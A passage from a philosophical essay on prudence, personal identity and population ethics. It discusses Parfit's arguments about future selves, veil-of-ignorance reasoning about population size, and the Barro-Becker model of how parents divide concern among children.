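This creates a gap in the case against imprudence. Suppose a boy starts smoking although he knows he may suffer for it fifty years later. Parfit can't call him irrational merely because smoking is worse for him. Parfit suggests calling the boy's choice morally wrong instead, because the old man he will become is like a member of a future generation, who has no vote and can't defend himself. Chappell adds that a law against smoking might then not be paternalistic, since it would protect someone who is almost a different person from the smoker.

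But a reason to care about the old man isn't a reason to care about strangers. Suppose Anna is completely selfish. She gives a weight of 1 to her welfare tomorrow, 1 to her welfare in forty years and 0 to a stranger's. Parfit persuades her that she will be only weakly connected to herself in forty years, and she lowers that weight to 0.3. It is now closer to the stranger's weight, but the stranger's is still 0, so Anna has become less prudent without becoming more generous.

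Parfit needs a moral premise to give the stranger more weight. He offers an impartial principle of beneficence, under which the boy's choice is wrong because it increases the sum of suffering. He also offers an alternative that isn't impartial: we have special obligations to our future selves, like those we have to our parents, pupils or patients. Anna could accept these obligations and still ignore strangers.

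Some philosophers think that continuity gives us no reason for special concern about our own futures. Parfit calls this the Extreme Claim and says he has found no argument that proves or refutes it. John Perry, who makes a claim of this kind, holds that we have some reason to prevent a stranger's pain, and only the same reason to prevent our own unless the pain would interfere with our projects. This leads to impartiality only because Perry begins with a reason to help strangers. Someone who began with only self-concern and accepted the claim would end up with no concern for anyone.

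Chappell reconstructs an argument of Parfit's that applies more directly to strangers. Egoists say Anna shouldn't prefer a small benefit today to a much larger one next year, because a pain feels just as bad whenever it comes. But it also feels just as bad whoever has it. If Anna can ask why she should make sacrifices for other people, she can equally ask why she should make them now for her later self. Parfit thinks a theory of rationality should treat persons and times the same way.

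In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, Adams (1989) rejects egoism too, but doesn't see why an egoist needs a special argument for treating persons and times differently. Parfit himself gives rational importance to pain and none to the smell of eucalyptus without arguing for it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody disputes that pain matters more than a smell, whereas egoists and their critics disagree about whether one's own pain matters more than a stranger's. But even if Parfit is right, Anna can be consistent either by becoming neutral about both persons and times or by caring only about what she wants now.

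The weakness of our links to our own futures may have more effect on people who already care about others. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) asks whether we should let a child undergo hardship for a greater benefit years later. Most people find this easier to justify if the benefit will go to the same person as an adult than if it will go to somebody else. If the child and the adult are only loosely connected, we might treat the two cases more alike, either objecting to the hardship in both or in neither. Parfit thinks there is more support for objecting in neither, because the boundaries between lives seem less important if each life is less unified, though he doesn't claim that this follows. His argument could change how an impartial person distributes benefits and burdens, but it doesn't give a selfish person a reason to become impartial.

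### Choosing without knowing who one is

Another approach keeps Anna fully self-interested but removes her knowledge of who she is. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that we think about moral questions by imagining that we are choosing between societies, with an equal chance of being each member of the one we choose. The philosopher John Rawls, who rejected the assumption of equal chances, called this ignorance a "veil".

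Suppose Anna chooses between a small population and a large one. In the last row below, there are ten possible people. Two of them exist in the small population and five in the large one, and never existing counts as zero.

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of each person | 90, 70 | 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 |
| Expected welfare with an equal chance of being each actual person | 160/2 = 80 | 200/5 = 40 |
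| Expected welfare with an equal chance of being each possible person | 160/10 = 16 | 200/10 = 20 |

If Anna is certain to exist, she divides each population's total welfare by the number of people in it, so she ranks the populations by average welfare and chooses the small one. *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) uses this reasoning to support the average view. If she might never exist, she divides both totals by the same number, so she ranks the populations by total welfare and chooses the large one.

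*Against the Repugnant Conclusion* objects that the second calculation can't work, because infinitely many possible people will never exist. However, Anna only needs to include people who would exist in at least one of the populations she is comparing. Here there are at most seven such people, and dividing by seven gives the same ranking as dividing by ten.

Assigning non-existence a value of zero is harder to defend. If Anna values non-existence at 15, the small population is worth (160 + 8 × 15)/10 = 28 to her and the large one (200 + 5 × 15)/10 = 27.5, so she prefers the small one. Her ranking of populations now matches that of a critical-level view with the critical level at 15. She therefore can't use the veil to choose an axiology until she has decided how good or bad it would be for her never to exist.

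Anna can't get an answer from self-interest if Broome is right that existing can't be better for someone than never existing. Thornley notes that a parallel argument implies existing can't be worse for someone either. If both arguments were sound, Anna wouldn't even have a self-interested reason to prefer non-existence to a life of agony.

The assumption of equal chances is controversial even when the population is fixed. Lara Buchak uses a version of Harsanyi's assumption to defend a form of utilitarianism, but Weithman disputes that assumption in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025). Without something like it, a chooser who doesn't know who she is can't calculate her expected welfare.

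### Can Anna wonder whether she exists?

Parfit objects to both calculations. If Anna assumes that she will certainly exist, she isn't impartial, because her choice affects how many people exist. He compares her to someone who chooses a rule that is bad for women while assuming that he will be a man.

He illustrates the problem with two possible last generations. In Hell One, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million innocent people suffer just as badly for fifty years minus a day. If Anna is certain to be one of the sufferers, she should choose Hell Two to save herself a day of agony, even though Hell Two is obviously far worse.

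If she might never exist and non-existence counts as zero, she will choose Hell One. But Parfit denies that she can be ignorant of whether she exists. She can imagine a different history in which she was never born, but she can't suppose that in actual history she may turn out never to exist. Amnesia could make her forget her sex, her income or her name, but anyone who wonders whether she exists does exist.

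Anna could instead act as a trustee for one of the ten possible people, without knowing which. This is coherent, because Anna certainly exists and is unsure only about whom she represents. She would then rank the populations by total welfare, provided she counted non-existence as zero for that person. But she would be choosing for someone else's sake, so her ranking would no longer come from self-interest.

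Assuming certain existence also causes trouble when the number of people depends on chance. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) discusses Gustafsson and Spears's 2022 counterexample to the average view, in which only Bob is sure to exist. The following numbers illustrate the idea with a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option F | Bob has 90 | Bob and nine others have 10 each |
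| Option G | Bob has 11 | Bob has 91 and nine others have 10 each |

Option G is better than F for Bob, because it gives him an even chance of 11 or 91 instead of 10 or 90, and it makes no difference to the other nine people. But the expected average is 50 in F and only about 14.6 in G. Behind the veil, Anna chooses F because she will certainly be Bob if the coin lands heads but has only a one-in-ten chance of being him if it lands tails. Her procedure is supposed to represent everyone's self-interest, yet it leads her to choose an option that is worse for Bob and no better for anyone else.

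An egalitarian might still prefer F, since everyone who exists in it is equally well off however the coin lands. A purely self-interested chooser doesn't have this reason to care about equality. Every life in the example is also good, so a defender of the average view can't dismiss it by appealing to special problems about suffering.

Anna could also imagine being everyone without a lottery, by imagining that she will split into all the people whom a choice affects. Parfit discusses this idea, suggested by Thomas Nagel, in a note to his 1973 paper. Suppose Anna were about to split into one of the populations in the first table. On the additive view, the small population would be worth 160 to her and the large one 200, so she would prefer the large one. If she divided her concern equally among her successors, the values would be 80 and 40, and she would prefer the small one. The total and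 average views disagree about the two populations in the same way, but here the disagreement is about Anna's self-interest.

Nagel himself thought that splitting supported neither sum. Each successor would have only one life, and nothing in the others' lives would make up for his sacrifices, so Nagel took splitting to support a strict ban on compensating one person's loss with another's gain. Parfit replied that Anna would be related to each life in the same way whether she lived them all at once or one after another.

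Whichever model we use, the real Anna knows who she is and won't become everybody. She can agree about what she would choose behind the veil, see that acting on that choice would cost her half her income, and still keep the money. She has a reason to act on the imagined choice only if she already wants to be impartial.

### Concern for children and grandchildren

Most parents care about future people without any veil. In the late 1980s the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker built a model of how many children people have and how much they leave them. In this model, a parent's welfare depends on what she consumes and on the welfare of her children, and the weight she gives to each child falls as the number of children, *n*, rises:

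weight of each child = *αn*^(−*ε*)

Here *α* is the weight she would give to an only child, and *ε* determines how quickly her concern per child falls as the number of children, *n*, grows. If the children are equally well off, her total concern for them is *n* times her concern per child, or *αn*^(1−*ε*). The table leaves out *α* and shows the results for a hundred children.

| *ε* | Concern for each child | Total concern for 100 children |
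|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

If *ε* is 0, every child counts in full however many there are, as on the additive view of self-interest with full-strength links. If *ε* is 1, the parent divides a fixed amount of concern equally among the children, as on the shared-out view. Barro and Becker use values between these extremes. If Anna applies the formula to Lefty and Righty, with *α* equal to 1, she should save her money when 6 × 2^(1−*ε*) is greater than 10, that is, when *ε* is below about 0.26.

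An intermediate value of *ε* keeps some of the drawbacks of both extremes. The formula is equivalent to multiplying average welfare by *n*^(1−*ε*). Unless *ε* is 1, this factor grows without limit as *n* increases, so enough barely happy children are better for the parent than one very happy child. If *ε* is 0.5, slightly more than a million children at welfare 0.1 outweigh one at 100. Unless *ε* is 0, adding a happy child can also lower the result. With *ε* at 0.5, adding a child at 10 to a child at 90 lowers it from 90 to about 71.

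Concern can also extend to later generations, because a child's welfare in the model includes her concern for her own children. Suppose everyone has two children and *α* is 0.6. The tenth generation will then have 1,024 descendants. If they are equally well off, the founder's total concern for them is about 6.2 times her concern for herself if *ε* is 0, about 0.19 times if it is 0.5, and about 0.006 times if it is 1. A parent with a low *ε* could therefore have a large stake in the distant future, like Gustafsson and Kosonen's self-interested person with many simulated successors.

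Even if *ε* were 0 and *α* were 1, her concern would cover only her own descendants, and her neighbour's children would still have a weight of 0. Marriage complicates this, because in the basic model each child has one parent. With two parents each, a descendant in the tenth generation could have as many as 1,024 ancestors in the founder's generation. The founder would share that descendant with hundreds of strangers, who would all have a reason to want the descendant's life to go well.

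Among Parfit's imaginary people who regularly fuse and divide, this overlap could eventually be complete. Everyone who lived before one date could be an ancestral self of everyone who lived after some later date. Someone who cared equally about everybody continuous with her would then want the same things for the distant future as an impartial person. But she would have no reason of this kind to help a dying neighbour. If her concern also weakened with each generation, as it does when *α* is below 1, it might almost disappear before everyone's descendants were the same people.

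### What could justify a value of *ε*

Economists can try to estimate *ε* from how many children people have and how much they spend on them. Spending is an imperfect guide, because a parent with a fixed budget has less to spend on each child when she has more children, even if she cares about each one just as much. An estimate that separated concern from cost could help predict births and savings, and would be useful to a government that wanted to give parents what they want.

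If such an estimate were 0.5, a parent of four would care about each child half as much as she would care about an only child. One of the four could reasonably ask why having three siblings should make his toothache matter half as much to his mother. Telling him that most mothers feel this way wouldn't answer his question.

Parfit similarly argues that evolution would have given us concern for our own futures whether or not it was justified, so the fact that we all have it isn't evidence that we should. If evolution also explains how parents divide their concern among their children, parents' agreement about *ε* can't show that their value is the right one.

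Some philosophers think that all of a person's reasons come from her own desires. On their view, an accurate measurement of Anna's *ε* would help settle how much reason she has to care about each of her children. But it would settle this only for Anna, and a parent who cared nothing for her children might have no reason to look after them. Chappell describes Parfit's objection that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, even someone who doesn't care about it.

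A better way to choose *ε* is to ask why a sibling would be relevant. Siblings compete for their parents' time and money, which is a good reason to give each child a smaller share of these, but not to think that each child's happiness matters less. If Thornley is right that Lefty's importance to Anna doesn't depend on whether Righty exists, the same reasoning supports an *ε* of 0 for children, however little money the parents have.
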